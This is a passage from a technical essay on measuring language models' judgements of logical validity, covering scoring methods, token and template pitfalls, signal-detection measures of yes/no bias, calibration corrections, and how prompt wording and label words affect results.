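The 8B model looks clearly worse than the 4B model with free-form scoring, but it is two points better with forced choice. Most of the reversal comes from 113 replies that contained neither YES nor NO, which the researchers counted as wrong. Of the other 1,087 replies, 93.7% were correct.

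The 8B model's missing verdicts were probably skewed towards NO. Forced choice added 23 YES answers and 90 NO answers to the model's free-form totals. If the verdicts it had already given stayed the same, about four in five of the missing ones would have been NO. Free-form scoring therefore probably understated the model's ability to reject invalid conclusions more than its ability to accept valid ones.

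All the 4B model's replies contained a label word, and its two accuracies differ by less than a point. But it answered YES 618 times in free text and only 558 times under forced choice, so the two methods must have disagreed on at least 60 trials. Two scoring rules can therefore give similar accuracies but record different verdicts, which matters to anyone analysing individual arguments. The methods agreed much more closely when Qwen3-0.6B was given four worked examples first, differing on only 6 of 1,120 trials.

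The 84.8% is the relevant figure for a claim about what users will read, since a reply without a verdict is a real failure. But that figure is a poor measure of how well the 8B model tells valid conclusions from invalid ones.

### Tokens, templates and late verdicts

Disagreements can arise because the experimenter scored the wrong token. To a model, "Yes", "YES" and "yes" are different strings, as is each of them with a space in front, and they usually have separate logits. Imagine that a model gives these probabilities to its next token:

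| Token | Yes | YES | No | NO | anything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.10 |

Comparing only the words in capitals gives NO, by 0.25 to 0.15. Adding up the spellings gives yes, by 0.50 to 0.40. If $Y$ and $N$ are the sets of accepted spellings and $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, the combined margin is

$$m(x) = \log \sum_{i \in Y} e^{z_i} - \log \sum_{j \in N} e^{z_j}.$$

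This is no longer a projection onto a single direction $u$, so an experimenter who wants to compare $u$ with a probe's direction should also keep the single-token margin.

When a prompt ends in "Answer:", the space before the answer letter can be a separate token or part of the same token as the letter. *Mind the Gap* (2025) compared these options on a multiple-choice test and found that every model was more accurate when the space and letter were one token. Combining them also changed which model ranked first and reduced the gap between the models' stated probabilities and their actual accuracy by a factor of up to four.

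A label word may also take several tokens. If a tokenizer splits "invalid" into "in" and "valid", the logit of "in" is not a score for "invalid", because "in" could also begin "in this argument". The probability of the whole word is the product of its tokens' probabilities. This product tends to shrink as words get longer, so *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) recommends the geometric mean instead, followed by a correction for the model's general bias toward some labels.

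Using the geometric mean can change which label scores higher. If "valid" has probability 0.40 and the two tokens of "invalid" have probabilities 0.50 and 0.70, "valid" scores higher than the product for "invalid" (0.35) but lower than the geometric mean ($\sqrt{0.35} \approx 0.59$). The product is the probability that the model writes "invalid", so without the second correction the geometric mean favours "invalid" just because it is split into two tokens. Single-token labels avoid this problem.

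Chat models are trained with a *chat template*, a fixed set of markers that show where each speaker's turn begins and ends. Villuri and colleagues found that with a plain text-completion prompt, the chat version of Qwen3-0.6B had a margin AUC of only 0.60, while the 4B model still reached 0.981. The score also has to be read where the verdict begins. The first verdict token can only come after the marker that opens the model's reply, and a model trained to reason first may put another marker and a long passage before the verdict.

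Even when read at the right position, the first token may not be the verdict, because chat models often begin with a word such as "Sure" or refuse to answer. Wang and colleagues compared the option with the highest first-token probability to the one in the written reply. For Llama 2 7B, the two differed on 66.2% of opinion questions and 51.4% of questions from a general knowledge test. The model's accuracy on the knowledge test was 41.0% when scored by the written reply and 34.9% when scored by the first token. *Look at the Text* (2024) found a larger accuracy gap for Gemma 7B, which scored 50.8% by the written reply and 30.2% by the first token.

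An example in the prompt can strongly affect the first token. When the prompt showed the format with "Answer: C", Llama 2 70B's first-token choice was C about 85% of the time, compared with 32.1% when the instructions only asked it to begin with a letter. The written answers were spread more evenly. These models are old, and even then the larger ones had fewer mismatches between the first token and the written answer. Still, generating a few dozen replies and looking at their opening tokens is a quick check before scoring thousands of prompts by logit.

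### Repeated sampling without logits

When only text is available, the experimenter can ask the same question $n$ times and count the $k$ "valid" replies. This requires temperature 1, the setting at which the software draws tokens at random according to the model's probabilities. At temperature 0 it always picks the most probable token, so repeating the question adds no information.

If the model answers at once with one of the two label words, the share $k/n$ estimates $1/(1+e^{-m})$, and the margin can be recovered as

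$$\hat{m} = \ln \frac{k}{n-k}.$$

With 20 samples and a true rate near one half, the estimate has a standard error of 11 percentage points. Large margins are also hard to tell apart. The model will answer "valid" in all 20 samples about 70% of the time for an argument with a margin of 4, and about 95% of the time for one with a margin of 6, so the two arguments will usually get the same score. Ties count half in the AUC, so a model that ranks arguments well can get a lower AUC than it would with logits.

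### Scoring a whole sentence

Some experiments score complete sentences, such as "The argument is valid." or a possible conclusion. The probability of a sentence $y$ with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_\ell$ is

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{j=1}^{\ell} P(y_j \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{j-1}).$$

Longer sentences are at a disadvantage because every extra token multiplies the sentence's probability by a number no greater than 1. "Some chemists are not artists" has one more word than "Some chemists are artists". If every word were one token with probability 0.5, the longer conclusion would score half as much, whatever the premises were. A common remedy is to average the log-probabilities over the tokens.

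Different wordings of the same answer compete for probability, and averaging does not correct for this. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West et al., 2021) gives the example of someone who wants to submerge himself in water. The right option is "Whirlpool bath", but a model gives much of its probability to "Bathtub", which is not on the list. In a validity task, "The argument is invalid" competes with "This is not a valid argument" and "The conclusion doesn't follow". If there are more natural ways to reject an argument than to accept it, each wording of the rejection gets a smaller share of the probability.

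Their correction is the kind of subtraction that Eisape and colleagues made, except that the baseline is the answer's probability after a short neutral prompt $b$, such as "the answer is:":

$$\text{score}(y) = \log P(y \mid x) - \log P(y \mid b).$$

Suppose "valid" has probability 0.020 after the question and 0.010 after the neutral prompt, while "invalid" has probabilities of 0.012 and 0.003. Uncorrected scoring selects "valid" because it is more likely after the question, but corrected scoring selects "invalid" because its probability is four times as high after the question as after the neutral prompt, compared with twice as high for "valid".

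The correction gave the best or joint best result on most of the datasets Holtzman and colleagues tried, but it was less reliable on the task closest to validity, judging whether one sentence follows from another. On that task, it raised the largest GPT-3 model's score from 56.0% to 64.3% but lowered a smaller model's score from 55.2% to 48.7%.

With two fixed answers and one neutral prompt, the effect is easy to work out. The corrected score for "valid" minus that for "invalid" is

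$$m(x) - m(b),$$

where $m$ is now the difference between the two answers' log-probabilities. Since $m(b)$ is the same for every argument, the correction is a uniform shift, which can change many verdicts but not the AUC.

Lampinen and colleagues used this correction for their syllogisms. The answers were "The argument is valid." and "The argument is invalid.", and the neutral prompt was the task instructions followed by "Answer:". Their appendix gives the rule as a difference of likelihoods. Taken literally, that rule would pick "valid" in the example above, because 0.010 is a bigger increase than 0.009. But elsewhere they describe their scores as corrected log-probabilities, so they probably used the logarithmic version.

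When the test was repeated without the correction, several models called every argument valid. The models that called some arguments valid and others invalid still accepted more arguments with believable conclusions than with unbelievable ones. The correction therefore had a large effect on accuracy but did not create the content effect.

Lampinen and colleagues used uncorrected likelihoods for another task, in which the model completed sentences such as "If seas are smaller than puddles, then puddles are…" with "bigger than seas" or "smaller than seas". The neutral prompt would give the familiar completion a higher probability, and subtracting it would remove the influence of belief that the experiment was meant to measure. The same problem arises whenever the scored text is the conclusion itself, unless no conclusion is more believable than another, as with the nouns Eisape and colleagues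 used.

### Reasoning before the verdict

All these scores change if the model writes out its reasoning first. When Bertolazzi and colleagues told models to think step by step and put the final answer after four hash signs, Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy changed as follows:

| Arguments | Immediate verdict | Verdict after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable | 100.0% | 98.7% |
| Valid, unbelievable | 60.9% | 93.1% |
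| Invalid, believable | 67.5% | 86.7% |
| Invalid, unbelievable | 98.0% | 100.0% |

The gains are in the two groups where belief and logic conflict. Average accuracy rose for all ten models, but not in every group. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 89.7% to 87.4% on valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions, a difference of two arguments.

Missing verdicts may have inflated some of the gains. Gemma-3-4B's immediate verdicts were right on 72.41% of the valid, unbelievable arguments (63 out of 87), and its verdicts after reasoning were right on 85.53%. No whole number out of 87 gives 85.53%, but 65 out of 76 does. Eleven replies seem to have been left out of the count, most likely because they contained no readable verdict. Counting them as wrong would lower the score after reasoning to 74.7% and the improvement from 13 points to 2.

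Asking for reasoning doesn't guarantee it either. Qwen2.5-7B mostly answered directly with two of the three step-by-step prompts, and Qwen3-4B did so with one. Bertolazzi and colleagues left these three cases out of their statistical analysis of prompting styles. Skipping the reasoning can have a large effect on scores. Qwen2.5-7B got 71.3% of the valid, unbelievable arguments right with the prompt that did elicit reasoning, but averaged 34.5% over all three prompts, so it must have averaged about 16% with the other two. Checking the length of replies would catch cases where a model skips the reasoning.

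Extracting a verdict is harder when a reply contains a whole argument. Maraia, Valentino and colleagues (2026), in *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models*, allowed up to 512 tokens for each reply and used two rules:

1. Look for a phrase such as "final answer", "therefore" or "the syllogism is", followed by "valid" or "invalid".
2. If there is none, look for either word standing alone in the last 200 characters.

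Matching only whole words stops the parser from finding "valid" inside "invalid", but "Therefore, the argument is not valid" still needs a rule for negation. It is safer to count a reply cut off at the token limit as missing, because its last 200 characters may contain a passing remark about what would make the argument valid.

The prompt in this study told models to ignore how plausible the statements were. The study's score is accuracy multiplied by one minus the accuracy gap between arguments where belief and logic agree and arguments where they conflict. Reasoning raised this score, out of 100, from 50.8 to 81.7 for Qwen2.5-7B but only from 30.2 to 34.3 for Mistral-7B. The reasoning scores come from one of three splits of the data.

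One of their examples shows how reasoning can fail to help. The premises were "All cows are mammals" and "Some mammals are not birds", and the conclusion was "No birds are cows". The conclusion is true but does not follow. The model's reply began by calling the syllogism a classic example of a valid argument, then supported that verdict with the outside fact that birds are not mammals. A parser would record this as a verdict after reasoning, although the verdict came in the first sentence.

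An immediate verdict and a verdict after reasoning answer different questions. The immediate one shows what the model can work out while processing the prompt, before it has written anything. After reasoning, the verdict also depends on the text $r$ that the model has written:

$$P(\text{valid} \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\, P(\text{valid} \mid x, r).$$

Scoring the answer after the model has written out its reasoning $r$ measures whether it can reach the right verdict with the help of that reasoning. The margin at the answer position becomes $u \cdot h(x, r)$. If $r$ ends with "so the conclusion does not follow", the model only has to repeat a verdict it has already written. A large margin at that point is weak evidence of how well the model's activations distinguished valid from invalid arguments before it began to write, and so is the output of a probe that reads the activation there.

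With up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning, Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy on the proof trials rose from 50.0% to 90.2%. Without reasoning it always answered YES, but correcting for that by moving the cutoff on its immediate margins raises accuracy to only about 81%, so the reasoning did more than remove a bias toward YES. Each run may produce different reasoning, so a single reply is only one draw from the sum above. Sampling several replies shows how much the verdict depends on which reasoning the model wrote.

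## Separating a habit of saying yes from a judgement of validity

A model whose margins rank valid arguments above invalid ones can still answer yes to all of them, because "yes" can have the higher logit for reasons unrelated to the argument, such as the wording of the prompt or how often the word occurs in ordinary text. If those reasons add the same amount $b$ to every margin, then

$$m(x) = b + e(x),$$

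where $e(x)$ is the part that varies with the argument. If $b$ is large enough, every margin is positive, however well $e(x)$ separates the two classes.

### d′, criterion and answer offset

Psychologists use *signal detection theory* to separate how well someone tells two classes apart from how readily they give one of the answers. Its simplest version assumes that the margins of valid arguments follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu_v$, and those of invalid arguments a normal distribution with mean $\mu_u$ and the same standard deviation $\sigma$. The measure *d′* ("d-prime") is the distance between the means, and the *criterion* $c$ is the distance of the threshold $t$ from the midpoint between them, both in standard deviations:

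$$d' = \frac{\mu_v - \mu_u}{\sigma}, \qquad c = \frac{1}{\sigma}\left(t - \frac{\mu_v + \mu_u}{2}\right).$$

A negative criterion means that the model calls arguments valid too readily, and a positive one that it is too reluctant.

An experimenter who has only the answers can estimate both from the hit rate $H$ and the false-alarm rate $F$:

$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}(H) + \Phi^{-1}(F)\right].$$

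Here $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the point on a standard normal distribution with a share $p$ of the distribution below it, so $\Phi^{-1}(0.5) = 0$ and $\Phi^{-1}(0.84) \approx 1$.

Models with similar accuracy can differ in criterion. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes two models that had to decide when a request called for a software tool. Averaged over requests that needed the tool and requests that didn't, Gemma-2-9b scored 65% and Phi-3.5-mini 64%. But Gemma rarely used the tool even when it should have, while Phi used it for most requests, including many that didn't need it.

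The formulas break down when a model gives the same answer every time, because $\Phi^{-1}(1)$ is infinite. The usual remedy is the *log-linear correction*, which adds 0.5 to the number of "valid" answers and 1 to the number of arguments in each class. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) uses it to analyse when models refuse requests. For a model that says yes to all 600 valid and all 600 invalid arguments, both corrected rates are $600.5/601$, which gives $d' = 0$ and $c = -3.14$. With 60 arguments in each class instead of 600, $c$ would be −2.40. Because $c$ depends here on the size of the test, we can conclude only that the model's bias towards "valid" is too strong to measure from its answers.

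The margins themselves avoid this problem. Under the same assumptions, d′ follows from the AUC, and the *answer offset* measures the lean:

$$d' = \sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUC}), \qquad \text{offset} = \frac{\text{mean of all margins}}{\text{standard deviation of all margins}}.$$

A positive offset indicates a lean towards yes. The offset is calculated using the spread of all the margins together, so it isn't simply the criterion with the opposite sign.

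Here is a constructed example. Valid arguments have margins with a mean of 5.4, invalid ones have a mean of 3.9, the standard deviation in each class is 1, and half the arguments are valid. Then $d' = 1.5$, and the overall standard deviation is 1.25, which makes the offset $4.65/1.25 = 3.72$. Only the threshold changes from row to row:

| Threshold | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Accuracy | Criterion | AUC |
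|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | over 99.9% | 50% | −4.65 | 0.86 |
| 4.65 | 77% | 23% | 77% | 0 | 0.86 |
| 6 | 27% | 2% | 63% | 1.35 | 0.86 |

Subtracting 4.65 from every margin and leaving the threshold at zero would give the same result as the second row. For balanced classes, the highest accuracy any threshold can reach is $\Phi(d'/2)$, which is 77% here.

Real models fit this picture only roughly. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) tested whether models could tell if German texts came from a person or an AI, using six pairs of models, each made up of a text predictor and the assistant trained from it. One sentence in the prompt gave the share of AI texts as either 20% or 80%. An observer who merely took that sentence into account should change criterion but not d′. The criterion moved towards "AI" in 48 of 72 comparisons. It did not move in the other 24, where the model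 gave nearly every text the same answer at either stated share. d′ changed by 0.14 on average, in no consistent direction.

The assumption of equal spreads is less likely to hold. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, fitted three models' judgements of facts and found that the ratio of the two spreads was between 0.52 and 0.84. Suppose invalid margins have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and valid ones have a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 1.5. The formula that computes $d'$ from answers then gives 1.25 with a threshold of 0.75 and 1.75 with a threshold of 2.25, though the margins are the same. An AUC computed from the margins doesn't depend on the threshold, so it is the better measure wherever logits are available.

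### 1,200 answers of YES

Qwen3-0.6B answered YES on all 1,200 main proof trials and on another 503 foils that a program generated by fixed rules. Its answers on the main trials have a d′ of zero, but its margins have an AUC of 0.887, which corresponds to a d′ of 1.71. Villuri and colleagues measured the separation of the two classes directly and got almost the same value, 1.72. The offset was +4.6 standard deviations.

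The best threshold was a margin of 2.93 logits, at which YES is about 19 times as probable as NO. If this threshold was close to the average margin, as it should be with balanced classes, the figures imply that valid conclusions had margins only about 0.8 logits higher on average than invalid ones. The model's lean towards YES was therefore more than three times as large as the effect of validity, but it didn't change the ranking because it was much the same for every trial.

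### Four ways to move the threshold

Villuri and colleagues tried several corrections on this model:

| Correction | What it requires | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 50.0% |
| Threshold fitted on other proofs | margins and labels for similar arguments | 81.0% |
| Centring on the median | margins for a batch, and the share of valid arguments | 81.0% |
| Four worked examples | solved arguments in the prompt | 81.4–81.9% |
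| Content-free calibration | margins for a placeholder | 55.9% |

The threshold was fitted on 29 of the 30 proof structures and tested on the remaining one, with each structure held out in turn. It hardly varied (2.93 ± 0.02), so the lean towards yes did not depend on particular proof structures, but different wordings of the question needed different thresholds. The accuracy of 81.0% is about as high as the ranking allows, since a d′ of 1.71 gives a maximum of about 80% if the scores are normally distributed.

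Fitting a threshold barely changed the larger models' accuracy. Qwen3-4B scored 92.7% with a fitted threshold and 92.3% under ordinary forced choice, while Qwen3-8B scored 94.2% and 94.3%. Villuri and colleagues describe the 8B result as a repair from 85% to 94%, but the 85% is the model's free-form accuracy, so the improvement came from reading the margin, not from moving the threshold.

Centring on the median needs no labels for individual arguments. The experimenter subtracts the median margin from every margin, so that half of them end up above zero. This assumes that half the arguments are valid, which was true of the proof trials. If the true share is $\pi$, then even a model that ranks every valid argument above every invalid one cannot exceed

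$$1 - \left|\pi - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|.$$

Placing the threshold at the median margin labels half the arguments valid, which limits accuracy when the true share is different. About 42% of the syllogisms in the 2025 study by Bertolazzi and colleagues are valid, so accuracy there would be at most 92%. If only 20% were valid, it would be at most 70%. An experimenter who knows the share of valid arguments can instead set the threshold so that the same share of margins lies above it. Both methods fix in advance how many arguments are labelled valid, so the corrected answers can't be used to measure a bias toward answering "valid" or "invalid", and each answer depends on which other arguments are in the batch.

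Four worked examples had nearly the same effect as changing the threshold. Villuri and colleagues took the examples from two proof structures and compared the margins on the other 1,120 trials with and without them:

| | No examples | Four examples |
|---|---|---|
| Offset | +4.64 | +0.01 |
| Positive margins | 100% | 52.2% |
| AUC | 0.880 | 0.893 |
| Accuracy from the first token | 50.0% | 81.9% |

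The AUC hardly changed, so most of the gain in the last row came from the shift in offset, and the gain does not show that the model learned the task from the examples. The examples also changed the order of individual trials a good deal. The rank correlation between the two sets of margins was 0.79, whereas a pure shift would have given 1. This reordering had little net effect on how well the margins separated the classes.

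Examples don't always work this way. Laubrock found that 16 labelled examples reliably raised d′ for short chat messages in 8 of 11 cases, so in those cases they also improved the ranking. Examples can also bias a model towards one answer. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, gave a 2.7-billion-parameter version of OpenAI's GPT-3 four labelled film reviews and asked it to label others. After three positive examples followed by a negative one, it called nearly 90% of the reviews negative. Its accuracy could range from 54% to 93% when the same four examples were put in different orders.

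### Why the placeholder failed

Zhao and colleagues proposed content-free calibration to remove such leans without labelled data. They replaced the review with the placeholder "N/A", which should make "positive" and "negative" equally likely, and in one case got a probability of 61.8% for "positive". With two labels, their correction and the one by Holtzman and colleagues both amount to subtracting the placeholder's margin from every margin. In this case, the placeholder's margin is $\ln(0.618/0.382) \approx 0.48$. The correction works if this margin is close to the best threshold. In practice, Zhao and colleagues averaged the probabilities for three placeholders: "N/A", "[MASK]" and an empty string.

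For Qwen3-0.6B, the placeholders' margins were not close to the best threshold. Estimates of the lean from different placeholders differed by up to two standard deviations, or about 1.3 logits, which is more than the average difference in margin between valid and invalid conclusions. If the margins are roughly normal, a threshold about 1.5 standard deviations from the best one would give an accuracy of 55.9%. Villuri and colleagues conclude that the lean depends on the presence of a real argument, so an empty prompt cannot measure it.

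Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023) report in *Batch Calibration* that, on a task pairing a question with a sentence, filling both slots with "N/A" made the model favour "entailment", apparently because the two strings matched. The problem is worse for validity judgements because any statement follows from itself, which makes "N/A, therefore N/A" valid. The model is then judging a valid argument instead of providing a neutral baseline. *Batch Calibration* instead subtracts each label's average score over a batch of real items. This is close to centring on the median and likewise depends on the mix of classes in the batch.

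The failure isn't universal, even for pairs of sentences. Bhatt and Ivanova (2026), in *RBCorr*, compared three corrections, including their own, which subtracts each label's average log-probability over 100 items with equal numbers from each class. For Llama 3.1 8B, the percentages of correct answers were:

| Task | Uncorrected | Placeholder | Batch average | Balanced average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
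| Reading comprehension, yes/no | 59.0 | 70.8 | 85.5 | 87.9 |
| Entailed, contradicted or neither | 49.0 | 60.7 | 53.3 | 54.4 |

The placeholder worked best on the second task, which is closer to validity, although the model's answers were still spread almost as unevenly over the three labels as before. Corrections estimated for one model or dataset rarely worked for another. An experimenter with even a hundred labelled arguments has little reason to rely on a placeholder, and could use those arguments to check whether it works.

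### Whether training creates the lean

Qwen3-0.6B's tendency to say yes did not originate in *preference training*, the stage in which developers adjust a chat model towards replies that people like. Such training could teach a model to say yes, since people tend to like agreement, but Villuri and colleagues found that the version of Qwen3-0.6B that has only learned to continue text also answered YES to nearly everything, with an offset of +2.6 and a margin AUC of 0.91. The untuned 4B model had an offset of −0.2 and scored 91.4%, so the tendency looks like a weakness of small models.

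It is unclear whether later training strengthened the lean toward yes. The +2.6 offset was measured with plain text to complete and the +4.6 offset with a chat template, and the format alone can change the margins substantially.

A model may favour one answer partly because the word for it is more common in ordinary text. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-3 sort descriptions into 14 equally represented topics, and it chose "book" eleven times as often as "artist". Across the topics, how often the model chose a label correlated at 0.67 with how often the label's name appeared on the web.

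Villuri and colleagues go further, claiming that training after the text-prediction stage neither creates nor removes the offset. Laubrock's results show that such training can have a large effect in other models. Two untuned models, OLMo 2 and Apertus, called almost every negated statement (such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China") false, whether or not it was. *Supervised fine-tuning*, in which a model learns to imitate example conversations, raised d′ from 0.80 to 3.36 in OLMo 2 and from −0.88 to 4.54 in Apertus, the highest value the test could record. Most of the change in the judgements about AI authorship also came at this stage, and the later preference stages usually added little. These results fit the evidence against preference training as the source of the offset, but not the broader claim about all later training.

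### Which way models lean

Qwen3-0.6B's lean towards "yes" is atypical, since several recent studies find a lean towards "no" in language models. Human survey respondents, by contrast, tend to agree with statements whatever they contain, which is called *acquiescence*.

In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025), five models answered questions about legal texts, first as a choice between two named options and then as yes/no questions. In English, the yes/no version increased the number of answers matching the second option, which had become "no", by 31% to 203%. Four of the five models still leaned towards "no" when the question asked whether the model *disagreed*, so that "no" stood for the first option. There was no clear pattern in German or Polish. Bhatt and Ivanova found a moderate lean towards "no" in 12 models, weaker in the larger models and in the tuned ones. *Systematic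 Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same preference for "no" in judgements of sentiment, and *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (2026) found it for every combination of model and language when the question was plainly worded.

In *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models*, Song, Yu and Yoon (2025) partly attribute this bias to models' tendency to say no when they lack the knowledge to answer. This tendency may matter less for validity judgements, because the premises supply everything needed to answer.

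*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) is the study closest to measuring validity judgements, and it found biases both towards and against saying yes. It tested 29 models on inferences with words such as "probably" and "might". For example, "Savir must be at the party" implies that he is probably there, but "Savir might be at the party" does not. The table shows the Qwen3 models' results on questions without negation. The last three columns are calculated from the reported accuracies, with equal weight for valid and invalid inferences.

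| Qwen3 size | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Accuracy | d′ | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 99.7% | 97.0% | 51% | 0.87 | −2.31 |
| 1.7B | 83.5% | 86.2% | 49% | −0.12 | −1.03 |
| 4B | 46.7% | 1.4% | 73% | 2.11 | 1.14 |
| 8B | 92.5% | 61.4% | 66% | 1.15 | −0.86 |
| 14B | 47.2% | 27.1% | 60% | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| 32B | 81.3% | 17.3% | 82% | 1.83 | 0.03 |

The smallest model again answered yes to almost every item, on quite different material. The 4B model tended to answer no and had the highest d′ of the six, although the 32B model was nine points more accurate. The difference in d′ between these two models is small enough that unequal variances could explain it, but their criteria clearly differ.

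Hasan and colleagues summarise each model by its *competence floor*, the lower of its accuracy on questions where "yes" is correct and its accuracy on those where "no" is correct. Only 9 of the 29 models scored above 0.5, the value for random guessing. The floor shows a lean towards one answer that average accuracy can hide, but it can't distinguish that lean from an inability to judge. If a model's margins were all positive, its floor would be zero whether they were perfectly ranked or all the same.

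Newer models still have such biases. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) tested ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models on moral dilemmas, using questions with reversed meanings and neutral labels to separate a preference for a word from a preference for the affirmative verdict. On a scale from −1 to 1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning scored −0.70 on word preference, which is a bias towards "no", and had almost no preference for either verdict. GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning had almost no preference for either word but scored +0.42 on verdict preference, which is a bias towards the affirmative. Every model had at least one measurable bias towards a word, verdict, label or position.

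Across the studies, models commonly lean toward one answer, and which answer they favour depends on the model and the task. A high rate of "valid" answers in one experiment therefore shouldn't be attributed to a general tendency of language models to agree.

### Margins that no shift can repair

Moving the threshold helps only if valid arguments already tend to have higher margins. Villuri and colleagues also tested Qwen3-0.6B on a maze task, in which an ant makes a series of moves on a grid and the candidate conclusion gives its final position. The model answered YES every time, as it had on the proof trials, so the answers alone don't distinguish the two failures. But for paths of four to six moves, its margins had an AUC of only 0.538. If the margins were normally distributed, the best threshold would raise accuracy to about 53%.

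The ranking can also be reversed. When Qwen3-4B had to answer "B" for a conclusion that followed and "A" for one that didn't, its AUC fell as low as 0.03 with one order of the options. Almost every invalid conclusion then had a higher margin than almost every valid one, so even the best threshold reached only about 50% accuracy, by putting every conclusion on the same side. The untuned Apertus model also ranked negated statements in reverse, with a d′ of −0.88, which corresponds to an AUC of about 0.27. It called nearly every negated statement false, which suggests a misplaced threshold, but Laubrock points out that a misplaced threshold cannot explain an AUC below 0.5.

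A single shift is also not enough when different groups of arguments need different thresholds. Wang and Shi (2025), in *Logical forms complement probability in understanding language model (and human) performance*, found that models favoured "yes" for arguments about what may be the case and "no" for arguments about what must be. These biases could cancel out when averaged over all the arguments, leaving an offset near zero despite too many false alarms in the first group and too many misses in the second. The same can happen with believable and unbelievable conclusions.

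## Wording the question and choosing the answer words

A model's lean towards one answer depends heavily on the prompt, and two prompts usually differ in more than one way. Villuri and colleagues mostly asked their models, "Does this conclusion follow from the premises by logical deduction?", with YES or NO as the permitted answers. An experimenter could change four things about that question:

| Choice | Example of a change |
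|---|---|
| Phrasing | "Do the premises entail this conclusion?" |
| Label words | VALID or INVALID instead of YES or NO |
| Order of the label words | "NO or YES" instead of "YES or NO" |
| Polarity | "Does this conclusion fail to follow?", which makes YES the right answer for invalid arguments |

If the instructions and the answer words change together, the experimenter can't tell which one made the difference. Chen (2026), in *Logical Judgments Under Pressure*, tried two prompts on Google's Gemma 4 31B with the same 256 syllogisms. The model scored 80.9% when it answered with 1 or 0 and 92.2% when it answered yes or no, but the instructions around the question also differed. With 1 and 0, it accepted all 24 valid arguments and 21% of the invalid ones. With yes and no, it accepted 23 of the 24 valid arguments and 8% of the invalid ones. The model accepted arguments more readily under the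 1/0 prompt, and either the digits or the instructions could be responsible. The confound did no harm in that study because Chen only needed a prompt that worked reliably.

### What each pair of answer words invites

Asking whether an argument is *true or false* can sound like asking whether its conclusion is true. Given "All flowers need water; roses need water; therefore roses are flowers. True or false?", a reader can reasonably answer "true", because roses are flowers, even though the argument is invalid. This misunderstanding produces the same errors as belief bias, and researchers can't tell the two apart from the answers alone. Bertolazzi and colleagues used "true" and "false" as labels in a separate task, where models judged single statements against the real world.

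*Correct/incorrect* has the same ambiguity. In *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2026) told 14 models that a syllogism is "correct" if its conclusion follows. They scored each answer against validity, then scored it again against believability, as if "correct" had meant "believable". The models averaged 81.7% on validity and 56.2% on believability, and Poddar et al. concluded that the models are good at logic but struggle to judge plausibility.

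The second score can't support that conclusion, because the models were never asked about plausibility. Validity and believability had matching labels in only 82 of the 160 syllogisms, so a perfect judge of validity would score 51% on believability. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was 99.6% accurate on validity, scored 51.7%. Llama 3.2 3B, which accepted only 16% of the valid arguments, had the highest believability score, 73.7%. A model that always answered "incorrect" would have scored 76%, because 122 of the conclusions counted as unbelievable, including all the nonsense ones.

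*Valid/invalid* names the right property, but "valid" is a technical term. In everyday English, a valid point is a reasonable one, and a believable conclusion can seem reasonable whatever the premises are. Defining "valid" in the prompt reduces the risk that a model will use this everyday sense. For Gemma, Chen defined a valid conclusion as one that is true under every assignment of non-empty sets that makes the premises true, and told the model to ignore real-world knowledge. This definition also specifies that every noun applies to something, which determines whether some syllogisms are valid. However, the experiment then tests whether a model can apply a stated definition, not how it interprets "valid" without one.

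The answer words *yes* and *no* avoid technical vocabulary, but many models favour one of them, and whether *yes* means valid or invalid depends on which of the two the question asks about.

The letters *A* and *B* have no everyday connection with validity or agreement, so the model must first *bind* each letter to a meaning given in the prompt. It may also be biased towards a letter or a position regardless of meaning. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) separated these two biases in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*. They found that letter bias affected the model's choices more, while position bias was less regular and depended on the model and task.

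Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, compared label words with the rest of the wording held constant. Four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters judged whether a statement followed from a short text or contradicted it. The table shows the AUC of the margin, averaged over the models and five wordings:

| Answer for "follows" | Answer for "does not follow" | AUC |
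|---|---|---|
| True | False | 0.865 |
| Yes | No | 0.864 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.833 |
| A | B | 0.812 |
| B | A | 0.767 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.738 |
| No | Yes | 0.514 |
| False | True | 0.510 |

"True" and "false" worked as well as "yes" and "no" in this study, but it didn't vary believability separately, so it can't show whether using "true" and "false" increases belief bias. Using letters as the answers lowered AUC by several points even when A was the affirmative answer, and by more when B was. Adjusting the decision threshold can't reverse that drop. The models did worst when they had to use a familiar word to mean the opposite of what it usually means.

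### The 120-configuration experiment

Villuri and colleagues gave their proof trials to five models from three families, using three phrasings, four label pairs and two orders of the options, for a total of 120 configurations. Three of the label pairs were meaningful words (90 configurations), and the fourth was a pair of arbitrary symbols (30 configurations).

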